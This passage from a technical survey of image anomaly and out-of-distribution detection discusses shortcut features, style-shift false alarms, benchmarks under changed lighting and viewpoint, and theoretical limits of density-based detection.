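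The shortcut affects normal inputs too. Zohrabi and colleagues use a toy dataset to illustrate how a biased classifier can be very confident about an anomaly with a familiar nuisance feature and unsure about a normal input from a rare group, such as a waterbird on land. An overall false-alarm rate can hide the effect on the rare group. If 10% of normal birds are on the unusual background, and the detector rejects 5% of all normal birds, all of them from that group, then it rejects half the group.

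### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

Measuring the false alarms directly requires normal test images whose appearance has changed. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022), the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) tests until then either left such images out or counted them as OOD. The paper proposed a test in which the detector has to accept known classes in a new style and flag new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, adopted the idea and gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which still shows a dog.

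Their simplest test uses a network trained on MNIST, a set of clean handwritten digits. House numbers from SVHN and handwritten digits from USPS also count as normal because they are digits, although SVHN images served as outsiders in the previous section's density-model experiments. The outsiders in this test include printed letters. The energy score separated letters from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.997. When the normal test images included the other digits, the AUROC fell to 0.255, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

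Only 22% of the normal images in the new test came from MNIST. The two AUROCs imply that the energy score rated a digit in a new style as more normal than a letter in about 4% of comparisons. It usually rated letters that look like MNIST as more normal than digits that don't.

FPR95 rose from 1.77% to 99.99% in the same comparison, although the detector's scores for the letters had not changed. To accept 95% of normal images, the evaluator has to set a threshold lenient enough for house numbers, and that threshold also accepts practically every letter. With the old threshold, most of the errors would have been false alarms on digits, so the operator can choose which kind of error to have but cannot avoid both at once.

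Yang, Zhou and Liu then tried a score that measures almost only style. They took the average and standard deviation of each feature map in the network's first layer, fitted a density model to these numbers, and used it to score test images. This crude score beat the established detectors on the old digit test, with an AUROC of 0.998 for letters and 0.999 or more for most other outsiders, which shows that a detector could do well on that test by being sensitive to style.

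Their remedy, called SEM, subtracts the style from the score of a classifier's features x, just as the likelihood ratio in the previous section subtracts the background. It likewise assumes that the relevant part x_s and the style x_n are independent:

log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

SEM raised the AUROC for letters in the new test from 0.255 to 0.967. In a medical test where the normal images were chest X-rays, some from other hospitals, the AUROC for detecting CT scans rose from 0.131 to 0.995. The gain was slight with small photographs of animals and vehicles, where SEM's average AUROC for anomalies closely related to the normal images was 0.757, compared with 0.725 for the Mahalanobis distance.

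SEM also missed far more anomalies when the old digit test used pictures of textures, such as fabric or stone. It accepted 90.69% of them, compared with 0.23% for the energy score. Style is a very good clue for detecting outsiders that look nothing like the normal data, and a detector that discards it may have little other evidence to use.

### Do detectors respond more to style or to class?

The digit test compares extreme styles, and its outsiders differ from the training images in style as well as class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a cleaner comparison in *ImageNet-OOD*. They started with ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and took outsiders from the larger collection it came from, so both sets had gone through the same process. They removed classes that overlap with known ones, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with the known class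 of ice cream. They also removed all organisms, because the labels for living things are inconsistent, and spent 26 hours checking the rest by hand. This left 31,807 images in 637 new classes.

They then asked which looks stranger to a detector, a known class in an altered style or a new class in an ordinary photograph. For this purpose an AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered known class looks stranger. The figures are averages over 13 networks:

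| Detector | Corrupted photographs | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

All nine detectors in the study scored below 0.5 on renditions and sketches. Nearest-neighbour scoring rated a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one in about 74% of comparisons. This method was the best existing detector on Zohrabi and colleagues' Waterbirds test, so a detector that is good at catching outliers that share nuisance features with the training data may still raise false alarms when only the style changes.

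Detectors may flag a painting more readily than a new object because the painting is further from the training photographs. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network to measure how far each image lay from its nearest training photograph, and compared renditions and new classes at similar distances. The energy score and two newer scores still detected renditions more readily than new classes. However, the separate network may have its own bias about style, which would distort the distances and make this result less convincing.

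A milder change, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, also made the image look less normal to detectors, although the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. ViM, a recent detector, rated the original photograph more normal than 99% of the images in the new classes, but the zoomed version more normal than only 61.6% of them. With softmax confidence, the figure fell only from about 99% to 95.3%.

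Some of this sensitivity exists before training. Detectors running on five networks with random weights flagged blurred images as outsiders and scored noisy ones as normal, even though such networks have not learned any classes and so should not make one image look more normal than another. The detectors also scored renditions as normal, which is the reverse of what happens after training, so random weights cannot explain the false alarms on paintings.

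Much of the apparent progress in detectors disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, a cleaner set of outsiders. A recent method called ASH-B beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points of AUROC on an earlier set, but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beat softmax confidence by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

Not everyone agrees that an alarm on a sketch is an error. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag changes of appearance because these can make a network's output unreliable. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's own results partly support this view. When they counted every image that the classifier got wrong as an anomaly, the AUROC of softmax confidence on renditions rose from 0.480 to 0.761, because the classifier got many of the low-confidence paintings wrong. Those alarms would be useful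 to an operator who wants a warning before the classifier makes a mistake, but not to one searching photographs for new kinds of object.

### Recent retests

Newer networks have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine detectors based on CLIP, a network trained on a large collection of images with captions. Adding changes of style lowered every detector's AUROC by between 3.7 and 7.3 points. The style changes affect both normal and anomalous images, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting whatever looks different. This makes the test fairer and may be one reason the losses are so much smaller than in the digit test.

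The detectors trained on a few labelled examples tended to lose more than those used without extra training. Noda and colleagues suggest that the examples bias a detector towards their own style. On satellite pictures from different years, no detector scored above 0.564, but the benchmark has no matching result for pictures from the same year, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from appearance. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), another satellite benchmark, attributes errors to appearance and reports that detectors often reject known classes when appearance changes.

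Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise and blur, to both normal images and outsiders. Detectors that rely on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. But when Lee and colleagues used the true labels to find the average normal image and the average outsider in the corrupted data, the direction between the two averages still separated the groups well. The corrupted images therefore still contained enough information to tell the groups apart, but the detectors' scores did not capture it.

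Full-spectrum testing is still in use. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies it to ImageNet and reports that its method does about as well as similar ones but worse than an older method, ASH.

### Clever Hans in detectors trained without labels

All the detectors in these OOD tests start from known classes. Factory detectors usually have no classes to learn, so the background can't help them predict a class label. They can still get correct results by relying on other shortcuts.

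Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to answer questions and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in three kinds of detector: a density model, an autoencoder, and a deep network that measures distance from a centre. They used MVTec AD, a set of factory images, because people have outlined its defects. For each detector they computed a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the anomaly score and measured its overlap with the outline. Their Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus this overlap, both out of 100.

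On wood, the density model had an AUROC of 0.947 and a Clever Hans score of 62.6, which means an overlap of only about 32. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the grain, while the real defects were small holes. The autoencoder correctly flagged a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, but its score came from fine details near the rim. The deep network flagged zippers mostly because of the edge where the fabric meets the white background, although the fault was in the zipper's opening.

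Subtracting an overlap from an AUROC gives only a rough measure, because the two quantities have the same range but measure different things. A blurry heat map would also raise the score, even if the detector were using the right pixels. The individual pictures are therefore more persuasive than the ranking.

According to Kauffmann and colleagues, more training data would not fix these detectors, because the errors come from how the detectors work. In images with many pixels, the distances between pairs of images become nearly equal. The density model therefore measures little more than the distance from the average image, and every plank differs from the average in its grain. The autoencoder fails when its reconstruction is far from any real product, because the error then reflects the bad reconstruction more than the defect. Averaging the three detectors' scores gave a lower AUROC than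 the deep network alone, but produced heat maps that covered the defects more often.

### How better images led to more misses

Misplaced heat maps do no harm as long as the detector flags the right products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) showed what can happen when conditions change. Its main detector, D2Neighbors, compares an image with the training images pixel by pixel. The anomaly score is a soft minimum of the squared distances, so the nearest training images count most. On five MVTec categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), D2Neighbors reached an average F1 of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught.

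To find out what produced these scores, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards one layer at a time. It first divides the anomaly score among the training images, giving most to the nearest, then divides each image's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from that image. If a two-pixel image differs from the only training image by 3 in one pixel and 1 in the other, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10, and the pixels receive 90% and 10% of the score.

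A pixel map shows where the score comes from, but not whether it comes from broad shapes or fine grain. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore added a layer that converts the image into frequencies and back. The two conversions cancel, so the score does not change, but the method can now divide it among frequencies at the point between them. In the two-pixel example, the low-frequency component is the sum of the two differences divided by √2, or 4/√2, and the high-frequency component is the gap between them divided by √2, or 2/√2. Their squares are 8 and 2, so the total is still 10, with 80% now assigned to the low frequency and 20% to the high one.

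On the factory images, most of the anomaly score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from the background. Nearly all of that part came from high-frequency detail, the fine differences between neighbouring pixels, which is irrelevant to whether a pill is cracked.

The amount of fine detail depends on how software shrinks the original photographs. The first version of the test used a quick method that keeps some pixels and discards the ones in between, which leaves a rough grain. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a method that smooths the transitions and produces better images, the detector's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

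The misses occurred because the grain had been adding to every score. Suppose it adds 4 under the old method and 2 under the new one, while a defect adds 2 and the threshold is 5. A defective pill scores 6 before the change and 4 after it, so the detector misses it even though the defect is just as visible. A change from smooth images to rough ones would raise the scores and could cause false alarms. In this simple example, resetting the threshold on new normal images would fix both errors, but someone would have to notice that a software update had made it necessary.

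Other distance measures gave different results. If fine grain changes 1,000 background pixels by 0.1 each and a defect changes ten pixels by 1, adding up plain differences gives the grain 100 and the defect 10. With squared differences each gets 10, and with fourth powers the grain gets 0.1 and the defect still gets 10. In the experiment, F1 did fall most with plain differences, from 0.93 to 0.74. Fourth powers did somewhat better than squares after the change, but F1 still fell from 0.91 to 0.83. PatchCore, which uses a pretrained network's features, did not solve the problem either; its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

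The fix was to blur every image slightly before running the detector. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. The blur improved the results even with the old resizing method, which suggests that the grain had already been obscuring some defects. However, blurring also makes hairline scratches fainter, and any resulting loss in detection could easily go unnoticed in results averaged over five categories.

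### What an operator can find before deployment

An operator could have found the detector's reliance on fine grain before the resizing method changed, because the analysis used only the existing test images, without examples of the new conditions or nuisance labels. Once the analysis has identified a suspect feature, the operator can vary it, for instance by resizing the same photographs in two ways, and count how many decisions change at the chosen threshold.

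Kauffmann and colleagues found a different shortcut in a network that represents chest X-rays. They used a version of the method that shows which pairs of patches make two images similar. Two X-rays of patients with COVID-19 were similar largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on this network had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) from the more varied of its two sources. That sample is too small for a precise rate, but the other source produced no errors. The similarity maps pointed to the problem without any information about where an X-ray came from.

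Heat maps are less useful for finding what a detector overlooks. They show how much each part of an input contributed to its score, and the noon fraud scored very low, so its map would show little. To find such a blind spot, the operator needs known anomalies with the relevant part marked, as in the factory images, to check whether the detector responds to that part. No one can inspect a map for every input, so a rare shortcut may never appear in the sample they check.

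Someone still has to decide whether the highlighted feature is a nuisance. Fine grain doesn't matter when inspecting pills for cracks, but it may be what the inspector wants to check on a line that sands wood.

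## How much do lighting, background and viewpoint cost in practice?

Factories control their lighting and cameras better than most places do, but conditions still drift. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya et al., 2025) warns that ageing lamps, stray light and changes in camera angle or focus may make a detector reject good products. MVTec AD, the usual benchmark for factory detectors, can't measure this effect because it has only one viewpoint and one lighting set-up. Four newer image datasets deliberately vary the conditions.

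### Engine blades

*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces AeBAD, a dataset of aircraft-engine blade images. Inspectors look at these blades through a small opening in the engine, so the view and the light depend on where the opening is. AeBAD-S, the part with single blades, has 521 training images of undamaged blades and 1,639 test images in four groups. One group repeats the training conditions, and the other three change the background, the lighting or the viewpoint. For the new viewpoints, the camera positions mirror those used in training. Every group contains both undamaged and damaged blades.

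PatchCore, the nearest-neighbour detector described in the first section, has an AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD-S. It is tempting to read this gap of 28 points as the cost of changed conditions. But as Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, point out, the two collections also differ in their products, defects, image geometry and overall difficulty. The group with unchanged conditions makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the AUROCs for four of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested:

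| Detector | Training conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.601 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.824 | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.719 |
| NSA | 0.665 | 0.488 | 0.555 | 0.559 |
| MMR | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.799 |

PatchCore's score already falls to 0.752 when the conditions are unchanged, so about 24 of the 28 points have a cause other than changed conditions. One possible cause is that the blades appear at different sizes and positions, while MVTec AD's products are roughly aligned. The new viewpoint lowers PatchCore's score by another 15 points, and the new background and lighting lower it by about one point or less.

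NSA, which learns from artificial defects pasted into normal images, lost almost 18 points on new backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to most of the artificial defects landing on the background, because the blades were not in a fixed place. Their own method, MMR, learns to fill in the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Of the three detectors that did best in the training conditions, MMR lost the least from a new viewpoint.

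The small losses in AUROC from lighting changes don't rule out a large increase in false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report that every detector they examined gave normal areas of the blades higher anomaly scores once conditions changed. If damaged blades also score higher, the AUROC may stay the same, as in the earlier example of the dim lamp, while a fixed threshold produces many more false alarms. AeBAD's results don't include false-alarm rates, so they don't show how often this happened.

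How much a new viewpoint hurts detection also depends on the viewpoint. The second part of the collection, AeBAD-V, consists of videos of several blades on a rotating disc. All three test videos have viewpoints absent from training, and PatchCore scored 0.711, 0.860 and 0.551 on them.

Results for the same detector can differ between laboratories by more than some of these effects. When Han and colleagues ran PatchCore on AeBAD-S in 2026, it averaged 0.641, compared with 0.710 in another laboratory's tests. Newer detectors built on large pretrained networks did only somewhat better in Han and colleagues' tests, with SubspaceAD scoring 0.736 and one version of AnomalyCLIP 0.789. SubspaceAD reached 0.881 after a correction that used eight normal images from the new conditions.

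### Real changes and simulated ones

Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025), in *Robust AD*, photographed metal parts, piles of packets and circuit boards under 16 changed conditions. Their collection, RobustAD, has 4,370 images. A detector trains on images from the original set-up and then has to separate sound from faulty objects within each changed condition. PatchCore's AUROCs were:

| Condition | Metal parts | Piles of packets | Circuit boards |
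|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Lighting | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.739 |
| Lighting, with automatic white balance | – | – | 0.816 |
| Shadows | – | 0.843 | 0.467 |
| Background | 0.749 and 0.835 | 0.512 | – |
| Scale | 0.809 | 0.753 | – |
| Position | 0.895 | – | 0.672 |
| Rotation | 0.883 | – | 0.685 |
| Position and rotation together | – | 0.617 | – |

The effect of a lighting change varied widely between objects. New lighting lowered scores by 22 points on circuit boards and 4 on packets, but on metal parts PatchCore scored almost 9 points higher than in the original light. The new light may have made dents and chips easier to see. New backgrounds also lowered scores far more than on AeBAD-S. On packets, a new background reduced PatchCore to chance level, although the colour of the box also changed in those images.

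Some of the loss on the two new backgrounds may come from the metal plates themselves, which were different from those used in the other conditions. These two test sets also have only 100 images each.

PaDiM, which fits a separate Gaussian to the features at each position in the image, had an AUROC of 0.9999 on circuit boards in the original light and 0.104 in changing daylight. A detector that simply couldn't see the defects would get about 0.5. In daylight, PaDiM rated the sound board as more anomalous in about nine out of ten pairs of one sound and one faulty board. The daylight images come from mornings, afternoons and evenings, so one possible cause is that a larger share of the faulty boards than of the sound ones happened to be in light close to the original.

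Simulating such changes by editing existing images would take less work, but Pemula and colleagues warn that synthetic changes often fail to capture the complexity of real ones. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold drops to catch more defects. On MVTec AD, artificial brightness changes lowered PatchCore's AUPR from 0.995 to 0.989, and artificial noise, the most harmful of four edits, lowered it to 0.977. On circuit boards, real changes in daylight lowered AUPR from 0.926 to 0.715, a much larger loss than the artificial results would lead an engineer to expect. Passing the artificial test is therefore poor evidence about a real production line, although the objects also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the simulation.

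Artificial tests can also reveal large weaknesses. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures but kept the defects and outlines. Performance fell by 1.7 to 16 points, depending on the method, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) took images used to test for missing or wrongly combined parts and found losses of 9.7 to 34.1 points when they dimmed the images or zoomed them out. They cite RobustAD's warning and make no claim about real changes. They also repeat its second caution, that a detector trained on the same edits as the test has in effect already seen part of the test.

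Better pretrained networks seem to reduce the losses on RobustAD. In their work on Renormaly, Cao and colleagues ran nearest-neighbour detectors on four networks and averaged each detector's loss over the conditions where it lost at least 5 points. The average was 19.9 points with DINOv3 and between 39.8 and 45.2 points with three older networks. These averages overstate the typical loss because they leave out the conditions that did little harm. They also don't all cover the same conditions, so they allow only a rough comparison between networks.

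### The same scenes in different light

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of lighting. It has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. The training images and one test set have regular lighting. Another test set shows the same scenes as the first, with lighting chosen at random from the four to six settings for each product. According to *SuperAD* (2025), these settings include underexposure, overexposure and additional lamps.

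The scenes are the same, so a difference between the two scores can't come from harder defects or different products. But the comparison slightly understates the effect of unfamiliar light, because the random draw includes regular light.

Contestants must also commit to a threshold without having the correct answers for these test sets. The score is F1, counted over pixels instead of whole images. *From Benchmarks to Reality* is the source for the table's baselines and for ISVL, which won a 2025 contest. The table also includes SuperADD, a May 2026 contest entry (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026, *SuperADD*).

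| Detector | F1 in regular light | F1 in mixed light | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.037 | 0.034 | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 0.154 | 0.080 | 48% |
| MSFlow | 0.218 | 0.090 | 59% |
| ISVL | 0.538 | 0.514 | 4% |
| SuperADD | 0.574 | 0.544 | 5% |

MSFlow, a normalizing-flow detector, was the best baseline in regular light but lost more than half of its score in mixed light. PatchCore lost only 8% of its score, but that score was already very low in regular light, so the small loss doesn't show that PatchCore handles lighting changes well.

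SuperADD works like the older PatchCore, but it uses DINOv3 and examines the image in large overlapping tiles. It also multiplies the pixel values of training images by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so that the stored features cover some variation in brightness. To set the threshold, it keeps an eighth of the training images out of the memory bank, takes the 95th percentile of their patch scores, and raises it by a fixed factor. Finally, it closes small gaps in the flagged areas.

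SuperADD's average loss of 3 points over eight products hides large differences between them. Its F1 fell from 0.116 to 0.004 on cans and from 0.264 to 0.184 on wall plugs, and these two products account for almost four-fifths of the total loss. Rice improved slightly, from 0.738 to 0.743. Cans and wall plugs were already the hardest products in regular light, and Roming and colleagues say that some defects on the cans in the public test images are barely visible to the human eye. A change of lighting may therefore matter most for defects that were already close to the limit of detection.

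F1 also does not show whether the new light caused false alarms or misses, a difference an inspector would notice at once. If half of the flagged pixels are defective and the detector finds 80% of the defective pixels, F1 is 0.615. F1 is the same if 80% of the flagged pixels are defective and the detector finds half of the defective ones.

### When light and viewpoint vary together

Whether a scratch is visible may depend on both the camera angle and the position of the lamp. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces M2AD, a dataset of 119,880 images made by placing 999 objects on a turntable and photographing each from 12 angles in 10 kinds of light. The objects are of ten types, including toy cars, dice, motors and teapots. Dinomaly, a recent detector, scores 0.996 on MVTec AD but only 0.813 on the version of M2AD in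 which it judges each image by itself.

That gap has the same weakness as the PatchCore comparison, since the objects and defects differ. The defects in M2AD cover a smaller share of the image, and resolution affects the scores. In a second version of the test, where a detector can combine all 120 images of an object, Dinomaly's AUROC for individual images rose from 0.830 to 0.883 when the number of pixels along each side was doubled and the lamps and camera angles stayed the same.

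M2AD also contains defects that a detector would miss however well it tolerated changes in lighting. The team chose images for the single-image test by training networks on labelled defects and discarding images in which these networks couldn't reliably find the defect. This removed about a quarter of the images of defects. Some of the failures may be due to weaknesses in the networks, but others presumably occur because the defect isn't visible in that light or from that angle.

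Combining more photographs of each object can improve detection. Dinomaly's AUROC was 0.830 for single images and 0.900 for whole objects when it combined all the views. With the larger images, its whole-object AUROC reached 0.930. But this requires 120 photographs per object, which would be impractical on most production lines.

### From scores to workload

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts and one is defective. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10 good parts, and one with a 20% rate flags about 200. If the detector also catches the defect, an inspector has to find it among about 11 flagged parts at the lower rate and about 201 at the higher rate. At two minutes per part, checking the false alarms takes about 20 minutes at the lower rate and about 6 hours and 40 minutes at the higher rate.

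None of the four collections uses a false-alarm rate of this kind as its main measure. AeBAD, RobustAD and M2AD rely mainly on AUROC and similar measures that need no threshold. MVTec AD 2 fixes the threshold, but its F1 counts pixels, so it doesn't show how many good products a detector would reject.

Recordings of machines provide more direct evidence. The machine-noise results in the first section amount to about 210 false alarms per 1,000 recordings of healthy machines, instead of the planned 100. In Sánchez Andreu's vibration data, the worst case is 166 false alarms per 1,000 normal windows, instead of one.

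False alarm rates vary even when conditions stay the same. For images of magnetic tiles, Deng set thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 10% of good tiles. Over three random splits of the data, the actual rate for one detector ranged from 4.8% to 12.3%. An operator who sees the rate rise by a few points after changing a lamp therefore can't be sure that the lamp caused it.

It is possible to estimate a workload from an AUROC, but only by assuming a shape for the scores. Suppose the scores of sound and damaged parts follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

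AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the operator sets the threshold to catch 90% of damaged parts, the false-alarm rate is Φ(1.28 − d). For PatchCore this gives:

| Test | AUROC | d | False alarms per 1,000 sound parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.991 | 3.35 | about 20 |
| AeBAD-S, training conditions | 0.752 | 0.96 | about 620 |
| AeBAD-S, new viewpoint | 0.601 | 0.36 | about 820 |

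On these assumptions, PatchCore would be no use for inspecting engine blades even from a familiar viewpoint, and it does worse from a new one. The last row also assumes that the operator has images of damaged blades from the new viewpoint to reset the threshold. With the old threshold, the number of false alarms would depend on how far the scores of sound blades had moved, which AUROC doesn't measure.

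## Can normal data alone show which differences matter?

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, imagine two companies that want to detect anomalies in cars, one looking for new models and the other for unusual driving. Suppose both train the same detector on the same footage of normal traffic. A new model driven sensibly is an anomaly for the first company but a false alarm for the second. The reverse is true of a familiar model swerving across lanes.

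The companies used the same method and data, so they have the same detector. It can't rank the new car model above the swerving car for one company and below it for the other. It could flag both, but then each company would get false alarms for anomalies that only the other cares about. One company needs a representation that describes the car and leaves out the driving, and the other needs the reverse. Reiss and colleagues conclude that the right representation often can't be identified without further guidance. More footage wouldn't help, because it would be the same for both companies.

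An algorithm might still be able to separate car model from driving style by itself. Each company would then only have to choose which one to drop.

### Separating the features without labels

Researchers call this kind of separation disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement is impossible in general without labels or built-in assumptions about the data.

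A case with two features shows why. Suppose a part's shape s and brightness b vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now mix them into two new quantities:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

These also follow independent standard bell curves, and they determine s and b exactly. So u and v could have produced any collection of images just as well as s and b could. An algorithm that has only the images can't determine which pair is the real one.

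Choosing the wrong pair can give a sound part in odd light a higher anomaly score than a defective part. Suppose the operator drops v, believing it is brightness. A defect that changes the shape by 3 then adds only 4.5 to the squared distance from normal, instead of 9. A lamp that changes the brightness by 4 adds 8, when it should add nothing.

The theorem applies to two or more independent features, whatever their distributions. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new quantity depends on every original feature and the data look exactly the same.

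Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real data may have some structure that a well-chosen assumption could exploit. To test existing assumptions, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images whose true features they knew. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the features. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point.

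Some models separated the features well, but identifying those models required knowing the true features. Reconstruction error and similar measures did not reliably identify them. Settings that had scored best on a different dataset, by a different measure, did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 54.9% of trials. All six methods were variants of one kind of autoencoder, so these figures may not apply to newer networks, although the theorem does.

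### Why a perfect density model doesn't settle it

A detector can also avoid the choice of which features matter by flagging whatever is improbable among normal data, but its results then depend on how someone chose to represent the data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this is true even if the detector uses the exact probability density of normal data.

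Suppose the brightness x of normal parts lies between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The density is 0.2 for a dark part at 0.1 and 1.8 for a bright part at 0.9, so the dark part looks more anomalous. If we replace each brightness x with its cumulative probability F(x) = x², the share of normal parts no brighter than x, the two parts move to 0.01 and 0.81.

Re-expressing data stretches some regions and squeezes others, which changes the density. If z = f(x), then

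density of z = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the slope of f. The slope of the cumulative probability is the density itself, so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 at every point. The dark part and the bright part are now equally dense, and no density threshold can separate them.

Recording the fourth power of brightness reverses the ranking. The density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 for the dark part and about 0.62 for the bright one. The parts haven't changed, and taking the fourth root recovers the original brightness.

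Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in any number of dimensions, a suitable re-expression of the data can rank the points by density in almost any order. In two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test, which checks whether a likelihood is too high as well as too low, fails in the same way. These failures can occur even when a representation holds only relevant features, so removing every nuisance would not by itself make low density a reliable sign of an anomaly.

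These re-expressions are designed to mislead a density model, and factories don't record the fourth power of brightness in practice. Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely choose such misleading inputs, but they point out that camera tuning and image processing also re-express a scene, usually for reasons unrelated to anomalies. Their argument shows that when density scores work, they do so partly because of the choice of representation, though it doesn't show that they usually fail.

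A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because both are divided by the same slope, which cancels. The operator then has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. This may be why the likelihood ratio worked so well on some pairs of image collections in Kim and Yoon's re-test and so badly on others.

A wrong model of normal data can detect anomalies better than a perfect one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the normal centre far below 0 flags only high values and reaches 0.921. The wrong model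 does better only when its error happens to match the anomalies. If they were centred on −2 instead, it would score 0.079, while the perfect model would still score 0.855.

They found a similar effect in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the measured spread of the normal features with an equal spread in every direction, the model fitted normal data worse but detected new classes better.

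Their other example is a collection of half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. Each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will rate an ordinary dog as far more anomalous than an ordinary cat. An operator looking for other animals would do better with a model that records only "dog" or "cat". Li and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail depends on what the user means by an outsider.

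*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites more general theorems showing that, without assumptions about the distributions involved, no method can be guaranteed to learn to detect outsiders.

### The cost of keeping every feature

An operator who doesn't know which features matter may miss real anomalies by keeping them all, because each added feature makes anomalies in the others harder to detect, as *No Free Lunch* argued earlier.

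The earlier example of a defect that adds 9 to the squared distance can also show how many defects a detector misses as a result. Suppose the detector compares each part with one stored normal part, and sound parts differ only in independent nuisance features, each with a variance of 1. Each nuisance feature adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two sound parts. The defect changes another feature, which is constant in sound parts, so it always adds 9.

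| Nuisance features | Average squared distance between sound parts | Standard deviation | Defects caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 47% |
| 100 | 200 | 28 | 9% |

With 100 nuisance features, ordinary variation buries the defect, and the detector does little better than flagging 5% of parts at random.

*No Free Lunch* derives a general formula for a detector that measures distance from the centre of the normal data. If an anomaly shifts one of d features by Δ, then for large d

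share of anomalies caught ≈ false-alarm rate + Δ² φ(y) / √(2d)

where y is the height of the threshold above the average normal score, in standard deviations, and φ(y) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For a shift of 3 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the second term is 6.6 percentage points with 100 features and 0.66 points with 10,000.

Real features depend on one another and vary by different amounts, so the paper also looks for the effect in real data. One test uses medical records with eight attributes, such as age and glucose level. Healthy patients count as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies. A nearest-neighbour detector improved as the researchers added the four most relevant attributes, then got worse with each of the other four. An operator with only healthy patients' records would have had no obvious way to find that order or know when to stop.

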